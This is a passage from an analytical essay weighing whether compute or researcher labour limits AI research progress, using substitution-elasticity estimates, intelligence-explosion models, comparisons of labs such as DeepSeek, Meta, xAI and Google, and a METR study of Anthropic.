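The columns hardly differ after a doubling but differ enormously at the bottom of the table. The example lab can ignore ρ when deciding whether to hire a 201st researcher, because the weights and prices determine the answer. But ρ becomes very important for a lab that could suddenly run thousands of AI researchers on its existing chips. Unfortunately, most of the evidence comes from labs that have stayed close to their current mix of researchers and compute, where every column fits about equally well.

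### What four labs' choices show

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from the record of four labs. They covered DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023. If the labs minimised their costs, then

ln(K/L) = σ × ln(w/r) + constant

where w is the wage and r is the price of compute. A graph of the compute-to-labour ratio against the wage-to-compute price ratio, both in logarithms, should therefore have a slope of σ.

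Whitfill and Wu had to guess at much of their data. Headcounts came from PitchBook, a company database, and included staff who do no research. Wages came from DeepMind's and OpenAI's accounts where available, and otherwise from job adverts, salary websites and news reports. They based the price of compute on GPU rental rates, adjusted for the speed of the chips each lab was probably using. They had no figures for research compute over time, so they took each lab's training compute from Epoch AI's list of notable models and assumed that research compute was always a third of it, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024.

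With compute measured in FLOP, the estimated elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers (σ) is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.66 after allowing for errors in the data. This would make them strong substitutes. If both had equal weight, 100 times the labour would make progress 35 times as fast with compute held fixed, and adding more labour could speed it up without limit.

They then replaced compute with the number of frontier-sized experiments a lab can run:

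E = x × K/T

T is the compute used to train the lab's models, and x is how many times less compute a test can use and still be good enough. If a thousandth of the compute is enough, x is 1,000. This version gave a σ of −0.10, with a standard error of 0.42. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers would add nothing unless the number of experiments grew with them.

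### Why counting experiments reverses the answer

A hypothetical lab shows how the same data can produce both results. Over several years, its staff and wages stay the same while the price of compute falls to a tenth of what it was. Its final training run and its research compute both grow to 100 times their old size.

Suppose the price of a FLOP falls to a tenth of what it was, and a lab buys 100 times as many FLOP per researcher. Measured in FLOP, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour is σ = ln 100/ln 10 = 2, which suggests that the lab has replaced labour with compute. But if a frontier-sized experiment now uses 100 times as many FLOP, each one costs 10 times as much, and the lab runs the same number per researcher as before. Measured in experiments, σ is zero. The lab spends 10 times as much on compute per researcher under either measure, so it may have bought more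 compute because the price fell, or it may have paid more for the same number of useful experiments.

The right unit depends on whether small tests can replace large ones, and the evidence is mixed. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, by a team from the University of Chicago's XLab, reports that the largest algorithmic advances historically needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. This supports counting frontier-sized experiments. But a series of small tests was enough to show the Transformer's advantage. A lab that is good at extrapolating from small tests needs fewer large experiments, so the right unit may differ between labs and between kinds of idea.

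Whitfill and Wu offer a statistical reason to doubt the version in FLOP. If it were correct, accounting for training compute should not have changed the estimate, but the estimate fell from 2.58 to −0.10. This argument is only suggestive, because both versions could be wrong.

A more serious problem is the assumption that research compute is always a third of training compute. This fixes the number of frontier-sized experiments, so the data cannot show whether labs ran fewer of them as they became more expensive. Since the regression also controls for training compute, the second estimate depends entirely on how headcounts moved with relative prices. A σ near zero could just mean that labs hired for reasons that had little to do with GPU prices.

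The method also underestimates research compute. For OpenAI in 2024 it gives roughly 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would cost about $23 million at the example lab's speed and price, but OpenAI reportedly spent at least $1 billion. The slope would be unchanged if every estimate were too low by the same factor, but nobody has shown that this is the case.

| Data or method | σ, compute in FLOP | σ, frontier-sized experiments |
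|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 only | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to isolate outside changes in labour costs | 2.77 | 0.13 |

When Whitfill and Wu changed how they calculated compute prices in the version in FLOP, they got an elasticity of substitution of 0.89, which makes researchers and compute slight complements. They nevertheless write that every check of this version found substitutes. The study also has only 27 observations, each covering one lab in one year, though the periods listed for the four labs add up to 25 years. Cunningham and colleagues, including both Whitfill and Wu, now call the findings inconclusive.

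### Whether fixed compute would stop an acceleration

Much of the interest in σ comes from the possibility of a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI algorithms and progress keeps accelerating without more hardware. In that scenario, compute is fixed while labour grows enormously, so the ceiling in the CES formula matters most.

Epoch AI has argued that a shortage of compute could soon stop such an acceleration. Inputs are often complements elsewhere in the economy. For example, Oberfield and Raval estimated an elasticity of substitution of 0.7 between labour and capital in American manufacturing. Epoch AI concluded that the same value in AI research would end the acceleration before efficiency improved tenfold, though it conceded that nobody had a good estimate for AI research.

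Tom Davidson's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) answers this argument. Davidson rounds the manufacturing estimate to ρ = −0.4, which gives a maximum speed of about 6 times today's with equal weights, compared with 5 for the unrounded value. Economists' estimates of ρ for other industries run from about −1.2 to −0.15, implying maximum speeds of roughly 2 to 100 times today's.

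Davidson finds most of these ceilings too low. He considers any ceiling below 10 implausible and doubts any below 30, because unlimited researchers could invent better ideas, design smaller tests, stop failing runs early and speed up all the software the lab uses. A washing-machine factory, by contrast, has no obvious equivalent to running a smaller experiment.

The interviews in the previous section give him only partial support. Multiplying the two most sceptical researchers' estimates of the gains from better design, smaller models and the absence of bugs gives a speed-up of only 1.3 to 1.6, while a third researcher's estimates give at least 40. These gains may overlap, and the question covered only the experimental part of a project, but informed people clearly disagree about whether a ceiling of 10 is too low.

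His objection to extrapolating from industry is harder to answer. The estimates often come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital changed by only about a factor of two. Over a doubling, a formula with a ceiling of 6 gives nearly the same results as one with no ceiling, as the earlier table shows. Using such an estimate to predict the effect of a million AI researchers assumes that the CES formula holds over a range where nobody has tested it.

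Industries also seem to replace one input with another more easily over long periods. Davidson cites the economist Charles Jones, who suggested that firms given a different mix of inputs eventually invent methods that suit it. AI researchers might reorganise a lab's work in days or weeks rather than decades, but they would have to find out which new methods work, and this could itself take experiments.

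The industrial figures also measure the number of workers but not their ability. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the lab's best employee instead of its median one. Compute might therefore become a limit later if AI systems became smarter or faster, not just more numerous. He adds that the CES formula treats compute as essential to every route to better AI, whereas a lab needs only one route that uses little compute, such as building better tools around existing models.

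He concludes that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0. He gives a 10–40% chance to an explosion that multiplies effective training compute (physical compute times algorithmic efficiency) by at least 100,000 within a year, without new hardware.

This conclusion depends heavily on the equal weights, which Davidson treats as a minor detail. Compute makes up 69% of the example lab's budget. If the lab's spending reflects its returns, α is 0.69, and with ρ = −0.2 the ceiling is 0.69^(−5), or 6.4, instead of 32. With ρ = −0.1, the ceiling is 41 instead of 1,024. So a lab could have Davidson's preferred value of ρ and a ceiling close to the one he attributes to Epoch AI.

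### The growth of compute since AlexNet

The history of AI research gives another reason to doubt that researchers and compute are strong complements (a strongly negative ρ). In the 13 years after AlexNet, the compute available for AI experiments grew by a factor of about 100 million, while the human labour in frontier research grew by a factor of only 1,000 to 10,000. If the two were strong complements, labour should have become a hard limit long ago.

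Suppose compute and labour were equally valuable at the start, the substitution parameter ρ was −0.4, and labour grew about 3,000-fold. Under the formula, adding 1% more compute today would raise progress by less than 0.02%. A lab in that position would have little reason to buy GPUs for research, yet labs keep buying more. With ρ = −0.2, the gain would be 0.11%, which is more plausible but still small.

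The alternative is that the inputs are balanced today and compute was extremely scarce in 2012. In that case, 1% more labour would have added less than 0.02% to progress in 2012, which is hard to believe because AlexNet came out that year.

Davidson accepts the objection to the simple formula, and says it makes him more confident that ρ is above −0.2 when K means raw compute. But he thinks the objection is weaker when K means near-frontier experiments, which he defines as tests using 1% of the compute of the largest training run. Their number has not grown by orders of magnitude, because the largest runs grew along with the labs' total compute. He guesses that effective labour, after allowing for duplicated work and weaker recruits, has grown perhaps tenfold. If ρ is −0.4 and the two inputs began equally important, 1% more experiments would now raise progress by 0.72% and 1% more labour by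 0.28%, so compute would be the tighter limit but more researchers would still help.

This version also explains why labs spend so much on compute even as it gets cheaper, since they have to buy more just to run the same number of near-frontier tests. But it weakens an argument in Davidson's own research note, that such tests can't have been a bottleneck because their number fell over the past decade and algorithmic progress did not slow. Under the same assumptions, a lab with half the experiments and 10 times the labour would progress about 1.5 times as fast as before, so growth in staff could have hidden the effect of running fewer experiments.

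A thought experiment casts more doubt on a low ceiling. If everyone at a lab worked at a tenth of their present speed with the same GPUs, progress would be about four times slower, assuming ρ = −0.4 and equal weights. Making everyone ten times faster would speed it up only 2.4 times. For a factor of 100, the slowdown is 26 times and the speed-up 3.9 times. Under the formula, today's researchers are near the point where returns to labour start to run out, which would be a coincidence.

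Davidson calls this probably the strongest argument against the version based on experiments. He replies that labs pay very high salaries and their researchers still ask for more compute, so both inputs must be valuable today. But high pay has other explanations, as the previous section described, and researchers' requests for GPUs do not show how quickly the value of extra labour would fall.

### When better algorithms stretch both inputs

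The CES formula describes the pace of research at one moment. Over time, better algorithms can make the same chips do more, so a lab whose hardware is fixed may still gain both experiments and AI labour. Models of idea production deal with this by tracking the level of algorithms, A. One way to write such a model is

growth rate of A = c × A^(−β) × (A^g × K)^a × (A^d × L)^b

K is the physical compute for experiments, L is the labour, c is a constant, and a and b are the returns to K and L. β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as algorithms improve. The exponent g measures how much algorithmic improvements increase the effective compute for experiments, and d measures how much they improve AI researchers.

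If K and L are fixed, the growth rate is proportional to A^(ag + bd − β), so progress accelerates when the exponent is positive. Suppose a and b are 0.5, β is 0.8, and better algorithms increase both effective inputs in proportion to A, so g and d are 1. The exponent is then 0.2, and each doubling of A raises the growth rate by 15%.

If the lab has to keep testing at frontier size and uses every gain in efficiency to build a more capable frontier model, better algorithms never let it run more frontier-sized experiments, so g is 0. The exponent becomes −0.3, and each doubling of A lowers the growth rate by 19%. The condition is hard to check because nobody can yet measure d well, since no earlier technology did its own research.

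This kind of feedback can even remove the ceiling in the CES formula. If better algorithms multiply both inputs by A, output also grows by a factor of A, whatever the value of ρ. Whitfill and Wu instead assume that better algorithms increase only the supply of AI labour. In their model, when σ is below 1, an explosion requires new ideas to become easier to find as algorithms improve. Human researchers alone could then cause an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. Their conclusion would change if a lab could hold the capability of its test models fixed and run more tests as training came to need less compute.

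In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) builds a feedback model that can be compared with data. In the model, research consists of many complementary tasks, some of which AI can do. Acceleration lasts only if AI takes over the remaining tasks fast enough and the cost of running it falls fast enough. When he draws the inputs from ranges based on published estimates, both conditions hold in 49% of the draws. He warns that this is not the probability of an intelligence explosion.

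The elasticity of substitution matters little to this result. Tadepalli uses a baseline of 0.61 and a range from 0 to 0.83, but learning the exact value would remove only about 2% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, compared with 45% for learning how fast AI is becoming more efficient. Even with an elasticity of zero, his baseline figure for the takeover of tasks would be 1.35, still above the required 1.

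Tadepalli's model leaves out compute for experiments, so it cannot show that a shortage of that compute is unimportant. The only compute in the model runs AI researchers, and its elasticity describes how far their work can replace that of humans. Tadepalli states this limit clearly and calls experiment compute one of the biggest potential bottlenecks. The model also treats the possibility that AI develops better research taste than any human only as a gain in efficiency, and it never reaches full automation. His data come from different periods, and estimates of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten.

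### Experiments that could measure substitution

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, argue that better analysis of existing data will not be enough. Counts of published papers leave out ideas that labs borrow from other fields, and a lab's headcount leaves out the outside research the lab uses. Estimates of the returns to AI research fall on both sides of the value needed for acceleration. Ho and Whitfill recommend targeted experiments instead, and Whitfill and Wu plan randomised trials to measure how far researchers and compute can replace each other.

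Cunningham and colleagues suggest a randomised trial. In its simplest form, one group of teams keeps its usual resources, a second gets more labour, a third gets more compute, and a fourth gets more of both. If extra labour helps much more when teams also get extra compute, labour and compute are complements.

An experiment to measure how well labour can replace compute has to change the amount of labour by a large factor. If labour and compute have equal weights, doubling the labour raises progress by 40% when ρ is −0.2 and by 41% in the Cobb-Douglas case (ρ = 0). Suppose luck typically makes a team's results differ from the average by a factor of two. A lab would then need more than 50,000 teams in each group to have an 80% chance of telling the two cases apart at the 5% significance level. With 100 times the labour, the predicted gains are 6-fold and 10-fold, and about 30 teams in each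 group would be enough.

The same problem affects their cheaper survey of research managers, because it covers only doublings. The answers could help rule out extreme values of σ, since doubling labour adds nothing if σ is zero and 47% if it is 2.58. But no manager can guess accurately enough to distinguish a 40% gain from a 41% gain, so the survey could show which input to buy next but not whether the gains from adding only that input eventually reach a ceiling.

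A lab can't hire 100 times as many people for a trial, but it could create the same imbalance by keeping a team's staff and cutting its GPUs to 1% of the usual number. The formula predicts that the team would then make 6% of its usual progress with ρ = −0.2 and 10% in the Cobb-Douglas case. A trial with sixty teams of three would use 180 of the example lab's 200 researchers. Half of them, 90 people, would lose most of their output during the trial, and their pay alone would be $90 million a year.

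Cunningham and colleagues propose a cheaper alternative that uses AI labour in place of human labour. A lab could give some teams 100 times as many AI research assistants while keeping their compute for experiments fixed. This is also close to the situation that concerns people worried about an explosion in AI progress. If progress barely improved, the cause could be a shortage of GPUs or the assistants' poor choice of experiments. Giving another group the same assistants and more compute would help to separate these explanations, because its progress should rise sharply if a shortage of GPUs was holding the assistants back.

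A short trial could still underestimate how far researchers and compute can replace each other if teams need time to reorganise around their new mix of resources. Teams would also have to keep their results to themselves, or those with little compute would benefit from tests that others had run. The lab could retest every team's best ideas at near-frontier size to find out whether compute should be measured in FLOP or in frontier-sized experiments. If ideas from teams with few GPUs worked at that size as often as the rest, small tests could adequately replace large ones, and researchers could make much more progress without more chips.

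## What happened at labs short of compute or of talent

No frontier lab has published a trial like the ones proposed above, but labs differ widely in how many chips and strong researchers they have. US export controls have kept the best chips from Chinese labs with capable staff. Meta and xAI have huge clusters, but their models have trailed the leaders. Google's researchers have competed with paying customers for chips.

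If compute limits research, a lab with a tenth of the leaders' compute should fall well behind, and the lab with the largest cluster should lead. If ideas and feedback matter more, a strong team should keep up with few chips, and a lab with a large cluster should achieve little without a strong team. If reliability matters most, a lab that has to train on unfamiliar hardware should lose months even when it has enough chips. Comparing labs gives weaker evidence than a controlled experiment would, because labs that differ in compute also differ in money, management and access to their rivals' work.

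### DeepSeek under export controls

The US began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, but the restrictions were weak at first. Nvidia could still legally sell China two slightly slower chips, the A800 and H800, until the rules changed in October 2023. Gregory Allen noted in written testimony to Congress that Nvidia's disclosed sales to China exceeded $9 billion that year.

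DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800 GPUs over 55 days. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models, gives an estimated cost of $5.6 million. That is about $2 per GPU-hour of the run, so it leaves out earlier experiments. The example lab could supply the same number of GPU-hours in less than six days, yet V3 matched GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on benchmarks.

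DeepSeek's V3 is good evidence that skill can replace some compute, though not as much as the headlines suggested. Training V3, with 37 billion active parameters (those the model uses on each token) and 14.8 trillion tokens, took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is a third of the low-end estimate for GPT-4o, which came out seven months earlier. If pre-training efficiency triples every year, a typical lab could have matched GPT-4o with about half its compute by the time V3 came out. On these figures, DeepSeek was at least 1.6 times as efficient as the trend.

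DeepSeek's later papers attribute more of its models' shortcomings to limited compute. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) says that model's knowledge of the world is narrower because its training run was smaller, and that DeepSeek will do more pre-training. The largest version of V4, released in April 2026, has 49 billion active parameters and was trained on 33 trillion tokens, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). That works out to about 10²⁵ FLOP, which is three times as much as V3 but only matches the low-end estimate for GPT-4o, released two years earlier.

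V4 also came out late. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* (2026) translates reports from the Chinese outlet 36Kr that a serious training failure in mid-2025 and a move from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's delayed it. Staff disagreed about the direction of training, and DeepSeek postponed work on images and video because it was short of compute and cash. It also lost core researchers to Tencent, ByteDance and Xiaomi. ChinaTalk thinks that DeepSeek probably trained V4 on Nvidia chips in the end, and that pressure to prove Chinese hardware could work probably caused the failed run. If so, export controls took up DeepSeek's engineering time as well as limiting its supply of chips, and a comparison of GPU counts would miss the lost time.

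According to minutes of an investor meeting, which leaked in July 2026, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, attributed all the differences from US labs in talent, models and applications to computing power. Zhang's *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources* reports that the minutes put DeepSeek's capacity at about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series GPUs, the same number as the example lab, and that most had arrived in the previous two months. Neither Liang nor the company has confirmed that the minutes are genuine. Liang also has a reason to tell investors that more money would solve the problem, since DeepSeek is seeking more funds, partly to expand its computing capacity (Fortune, 2026).

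Liang's claim in the minutes about training costs is hard to take literally. He says the largest US models have about 800 billion active parameters, and that DeepSeek could not afford to train one even if it spent all its new funding, about $7.4 billion, on compute. Training a model that size on 33 trillion tokens, as many as V4 used, would take 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP and cost about $275 million at the example lab's speed and price. Even if experiments cost nine times as much as the run, the total would be under $3 billion. The claim makes more sense if it includes the cost of buying the chips, generating attempts for reinforcement learning, and running the model for users.

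A transcript that circulated after the meeting, also unconfirmed, gives a more complicated picture. In the translation by The Low Down (2026), Liang says exploratory research needs very few chips and that "what it needs is ideas". He says half of DeepSeek's core researchers now label data, and that this work is limited by time, not money or chips. Earlier in the meeting he had said that good labels were too expensive for DeepSeek, so his account is inconsistent. But the assignment of these researchers is stronger evidence than his general statements about compute, because if half of them really are labelling data, he must believe that better feedback will improve the next model more than anything else they could do.

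### How far behind the Chinese labs are in 2026

DeepSeek's paper estimates that V4 trails the leading models by three to six months in reasoning. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), estimates a lag of about eight months across five fields, but only about two months on the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report.

The difference comes largely from tests that DeepSeek did not report. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of science questions, V4 scored 90% and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 91%. On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which models rewrite software in another programming language, V4 scored 44% and Opus 4.6 60%. A lab can prepare for a public benchmark, deliberately or not, so CAISI's estimate is probably more reliable.

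Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to about the end of 2025. For open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, it finds an average lag of four months since January 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute puts the gap for open models at four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder.

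| Source | Comparison | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-V4* | V4, reasoning benchmarks | 3–6 |
| CAISI | V4, five fields including private tests | about 8 |
| Epoch AI | Chinese models since 2023 | 7 on average, from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight models since January 2026 | 4 on average |
| UK institute, reported by The Decoder | Open-weight models | 4–7 |
| Leaked minutes, reported by Zhang | DeepSeek and the leading US companies | 12–18 |

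Most of these estimates fall between three and eight months. The exception is the leaked minutes, in which Liang may have been counting models that US labs had not yet released.

The size of the gap gives a rough test of how much compute matters. Epoch AI puts the average gap for open-weight models at 8 points on the Capabilities Index. At Cunningham and colleagues' rate of 15 points per tenfold increase in training compute, that corresponds to about 3.4 times the compute. But DeepSeek uses a twentieth of the leaders' compute, according to the leaked minutes, and the other labs discussed below have a tenth or less. If compute alone determined capability, these labs would be 15 to 20 points behind. They have fallen only about half that far behind, so something else has made up for a roughly three- to sixfold shortfall in compute.

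This calculation mixes different groups of labs and compares spending on all compute with an estimate based on training compute, so the factor could easily be wrong by half. The index may also overstate the abilities of models from labs that prepare heavily for benchmarks. A gap in scores alone is even less informative. Caixin Global (2026) reports that Stanford's AI Index found the top American and Chinese models only 2.7% apart, but the last few per cent on a test can take far more compute than the first few.

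Kimi K3, released by the Chinese lab Moonshot in July 2026, shows how uneven the lag can be. *China just erased America's AI lead* (Axios, 2026) reports that K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in one evaluator's tests of front-end coding, which covers the parts of a website that users see. But The Decoder reports that K3 was well behind the leading US models at exploiting software flaws. That comparison is uncertain because CAISI estimated K3's cyber capability from a single benchmark with 41 tasks.

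### How richer labs help poorer ones

In April 2026, Epoch AI asked how labs with a tenth of the leaders' compute could stay so close to them. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, and OpenAI spent even more. Epoch AI doubts that labs with little compute make up the difference by innovating faster. DeepSeek did develop GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method, but OpenAI and Google developed scaling laws and reasoning models, and the richest labs can also pay the most for researchers.

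Copying an AI system takes fewer resources than inventing one. Within seven months and with limited public information, a small academic team came close to matching AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures. Epoch AI's figures suggest the team used about half as much compute as DeepMind. After OpenAI released o1, several labs produced reasoning models within months. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and speculatively guesses that o1 took ten times as much.

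A lab that copies a method still has to work out the details and train a model, which might take three months while the leader moves on. The leaders can copy too. When DeepSeek publishes a method, OpenAI and Anthropic can use it on far more chips. If all labs gain equally from sharing ideas, a lab with ten times the compute keeps that advantage.

Distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, helps the weaker lab more. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from the exchanges with Claude that Anthropic complained about. At $15 per million tokens, they would have cost $1.5 million, less than the example lab pays for two tests at 70 billion parameters. DeepSeek needed only about 4 billion tokens to teach smaller models to reason like R1.

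| Model | Active parameters | Competition maths (AIME) | Science questions (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Distilled, large | 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Distilled, medium | 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Distilled, small | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% |

Ability falls quickly as the student model shrinks. Distilled models can also do well on the benchmarks their training targeted and worse elsewhere, which is why The Decoder suggests distillation may explain K3's uneven results. Epoch AI guesses that distillation shrinks a tenfold compute gap by a factor of several but doesn't close it. That reduction is about as large as the unexplained factor in the calculation above.

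A lab that trains on a rival's outputs is, in effect, using some of the rival's compute. So the Chinese labs' small lag does not show that they could have reached the same level with few chips and no rival models to learn from. It also doesn't show how they would fare if the leading labs kept their best models private, which Epoch AI thinks might happen. Tang Jie of Z.ai has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may already be widening.

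### Meta and xAI

Meta reportedly considered abandoning its plan to release Llama 4 Behemoth openly after the model failed to clearly outperform its rivals. In 2025, the company spent heavily on recruiting for a new superintelligence group under Alexandr Wang, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026). Meta released the group's first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026.

Muse Spark seems to support the view that talent limits frontier research. Meta's Llama 4 had disappointed even with plenty of chips, and results improved after Meta changed its staff. *Gemini is Cooked but GCP is Cooking* (Kan, Brookhart and colleagues, 2026), an opinionated article from the consultancy SemiAnalysis, rates Muse Spark 1.2 above Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash but still places OpenAI and Anthropic in the lead.

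It is hard to credit the new researchers with all of the improvement, because Muse Spark came about a year after Llama 4. At the rates of algorithmic progress cited earlier, Meta could have matched Llama 4 by April 2026 with a tenth to a third of the compute just by keeping up with the field. The new group deserves credit for gains beyond that, though some of those gains could come from what the recruits knew about their previous employers' methods. Meta also kept adding compute during that year.

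xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is the clearest problem for the claim that the most chips produce the best model. In September 2026, Epoch AI ranked its Colossus 2 as the largest operating AI data centre in the world. But Kan and colleagues put Grok 4.5 in the same group as Muse Spark, behind OpenAI and Anthropic, and Epoch AI thinks that Grok 3 and Grok 4 were probably inefficient for the size of their training runs.

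Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley* reports that Musk's SpaceX, which now owns xAI, agreed in May 2026 to lease more than 300 megawatts of computing power to Anthropic, a competitor, in a deal worth up to $45 billion over several years. SpaceX should have kept those chips if they were worth more to xAI's research than Anthropic was paying, so the deal suggests that compute was not xAI's bottleneck at that price.

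The deal is weaker evidence about Anthropic's research, because demand for its coding tool, Claude Code, had contributed to frequent outages and the chips may have been mainly for customers. What the deal shows about xAI may also change, since Kan and colleagues see both SpaceX and Meta renting out spare capacity in ways that let them take it back for research later. A new data centre cannot improve models that finished training before it opened, so a fairer test of Colossus 2 is to compare the models trained there with their rivals.

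Anthropic asked Meta for chips, and Meta debated the request but decided against it for the time being. Meta may have had a better use for the chips, or it may have preferred not to help a rival.

### Competition for chips inside Google

Google makes its own TPU chips and has more compute than almost any other company, yet some of its researchers left because they couldn't get enough. *Inside the AI compute crunch driving Google researchers to quit*, a Bloomberg report carried by the Los Angeles Times in May 2026, describes the case of Andrew Dai. He noticed that Gemini could not tell from a photograph who was winning a board game, concluded that Google would not give him enough compute to work on the problem, and left to found a start-up.

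Researchers could also lose compute they had been promised. Dai said that in 2024 Google paused some research projects for about a quarter because of a large training run, and some people abandoned their work. Ioannis Antonoglou, who had worked on Gemini, thought Google was giving too little compute to post-training. He left that year to start a company with a colleague who shared his belief in reinforcement learning. The success of reasoning models soon showed that they were right about the method, so in this case Google's problem was partly that it had misjudged where to use its chips.

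Noam Shazeer co-authored the paper that introduced the Transformer. In 2024 Google paid $2.7 billion to bring him back, in a deal that also included part of his start-up's team. That sum would rent about 123,000 GPUs for a year at the example lab's prices. Less than two years later, the Hindustan Times report says, he told one of his teams that Google had cut that team's compute in favour of another project. He left for OpenAI shortly afterwards, in June 2026 according to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026).

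These departures show that strong researchers need compute and will move to get it. A lab short of chips can also become short of talent, which makes it harder to separate the effects of the two shortages. But the departures do not show that Google as a whole had too few chips. Anna Goldie, another researcher who left, said that her start-up, after raising $335 million, had obtained about as much compute as Google had offered her to stay. If a start-up could obtain that much, Google could have given it to more of its own teams.

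Google chose to sell much of its computing capacity. Kan and colleagues estimate that more than 20% of TPU shipments from the third quarter of 2026 to the end of 2027 will go directly to Anthropic. When customers will pay for every chip, a research project has to be worth more to Google than the sale it gives up. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said the company was "compute constrained in the near term", but its researchers' shortage of compute depended on how Google ranked their work against its customers'.

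Google may have allocated its compute poorly. Google Brain, one of two labs Google merged in 2023, gave researchers credits that they could pool and spend on chips at a price that changed with demand. Now researchers who want more compute often choose short-term questions that might improve the next Gemini, according to Dai. Google co-founder Sergey Brin sometimes overrides the formal process, and Demis Hassabis, who ran Google DeepMind until August 2026, had complained that long-term research got too little compute. Google says its process is rigorous and balances customers' needs with long-term research.

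Kan and colleagues go further and argue that DeepMind has stopped being a frontier lab. In their account, Gemini 3 Pro was arguably the best model in the world in November 2025, but OpenAI and Anthropic then moved far ahead. They blame a slow and timid culture, departures from the reinforcement-learning teams, and badly allocated compute. Because all three happened together, Google's record cannot show how much each mattered. The best-known departures also came too late to explain the decline. Shazeer left in June 2026, the month after Google released Gemini 3.5 Flash, which Kan and colleagues call a "total flop".

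Their forecast that Google has no chance of regaining the lead is also untested. They made it in August, before Google announced Gemini 4 Argon at the end of September. Any effect of losing Shazeer, the Nobel laureate John Jumper and the former chief scientist Jeff Dean should appear in models that Google starts developing after they left.

### The chip shortage of 2026

Renting an H100 on a one-year contract cost 60% more in 2026 than a year earlier, according to SemiAnalysis figures in the Hindustan Times report. If the example lab's price rose that much, from $2.50 to $4.00 an hour, its annual GPU bill would rise from $438 million to $701 million. A researcher would then cost as much as renting 29 GPUs instead of 46.

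A higher price makes compute a worse buy for a lab whose research has not changed. The example lab would get the same progress from each extra GPU but pay 60% more, so its return per dollar would fall by 37.5%, and hiring might become the better choice. The rise in prices suggests that some buyers expect more from their chips than they did a year earlier. But many of those buyers want chips to serve customers, and some are signing contracts for more capacity than they need in case they cannot get it later. The price is therefore a poor measure of how much compute research needs.

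Contract terms can limit a lab more than the hourly price. Cloud providers now often ask for multi-year commitments, with as much as 30% paid in advance. For 20,000 GPUs at $4.00 an hour over three years, a 30% advance would be about $631 million, almost the example lab's entire annual budget before the price rise. A lab could therefore be unable to sign even if it had good uses for every GPU.

Small companies have trouble getting even modest amounts of compute. In 2025, a start-up backed by Y Combinator needed 120 GPUs for two months but could not find a suitable contract. The GPUs would have cost about $440,000 at the example lab's original price. Arcee, which builds open models, lost a deal that would have provided money and computing capacity when its partner's data centre ran late. Compute can be the bottleneck for such companies even when a frontier lab with long contracts has enough.

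### Labs that nobody remembers

DeepSeek is a misleading example of what a lab can do with few chips, because it is famous for having succeeded. Liang says China has far too many companies building foundation models. Suppose 20 labs each have a tenth of the leaders' compute and an independent 10% chance of producing a model close to the frontier. The chance that at least one succeeds is 88%, and people will study that lab to learn why it is so efficient. The other labs might have equally good researchers but less luck.

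The former Google researchers who told Bloomberg they had found enough compute outside are also a selected group. They were founders whose companies had survived long enough for them to be interviewed, and easy access to chips helps them recruit. Well-funded start-ups with famous researchers can also struggle. Axios reports that Lilian Weng was the fourth co-founder to leave Thinking Machines within a year.

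A fairer comparison would list every lab that trained a large model in 2024, including those that later gave up, record their compute and staff at that time, and rank them two years later. It would include an estimate of the compute each lab obtained through distillation, and separate chips used for research from chips that serve customers. Outsiders cannot make this comparison yet, because few labs disclose how they divide their compute.

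## What changes when AI does much of the research work

Comparisons so far rely on what labs disclose or what leaks. In a study published on 5 November 2026, METR drew on Anthropic's private records and concluded that AI models now account for most of a large speed-up in the company's research. In a lab like that, headcount understates the labour going into research, and the input that limits research can change without the lab hiring anyone.

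### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). It took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly for data analysis. The blogger thezvi reproduces METR's list of what it could see in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, including about 15 interviews, benchmark scores for unreleased models, and records of training compute, headcount, the efficiency of pre-training and RL, and spending on AI agents. Anthropic refused a few requests. METR did not try out the unreleased models, and Brinsa points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that it had not asked to.

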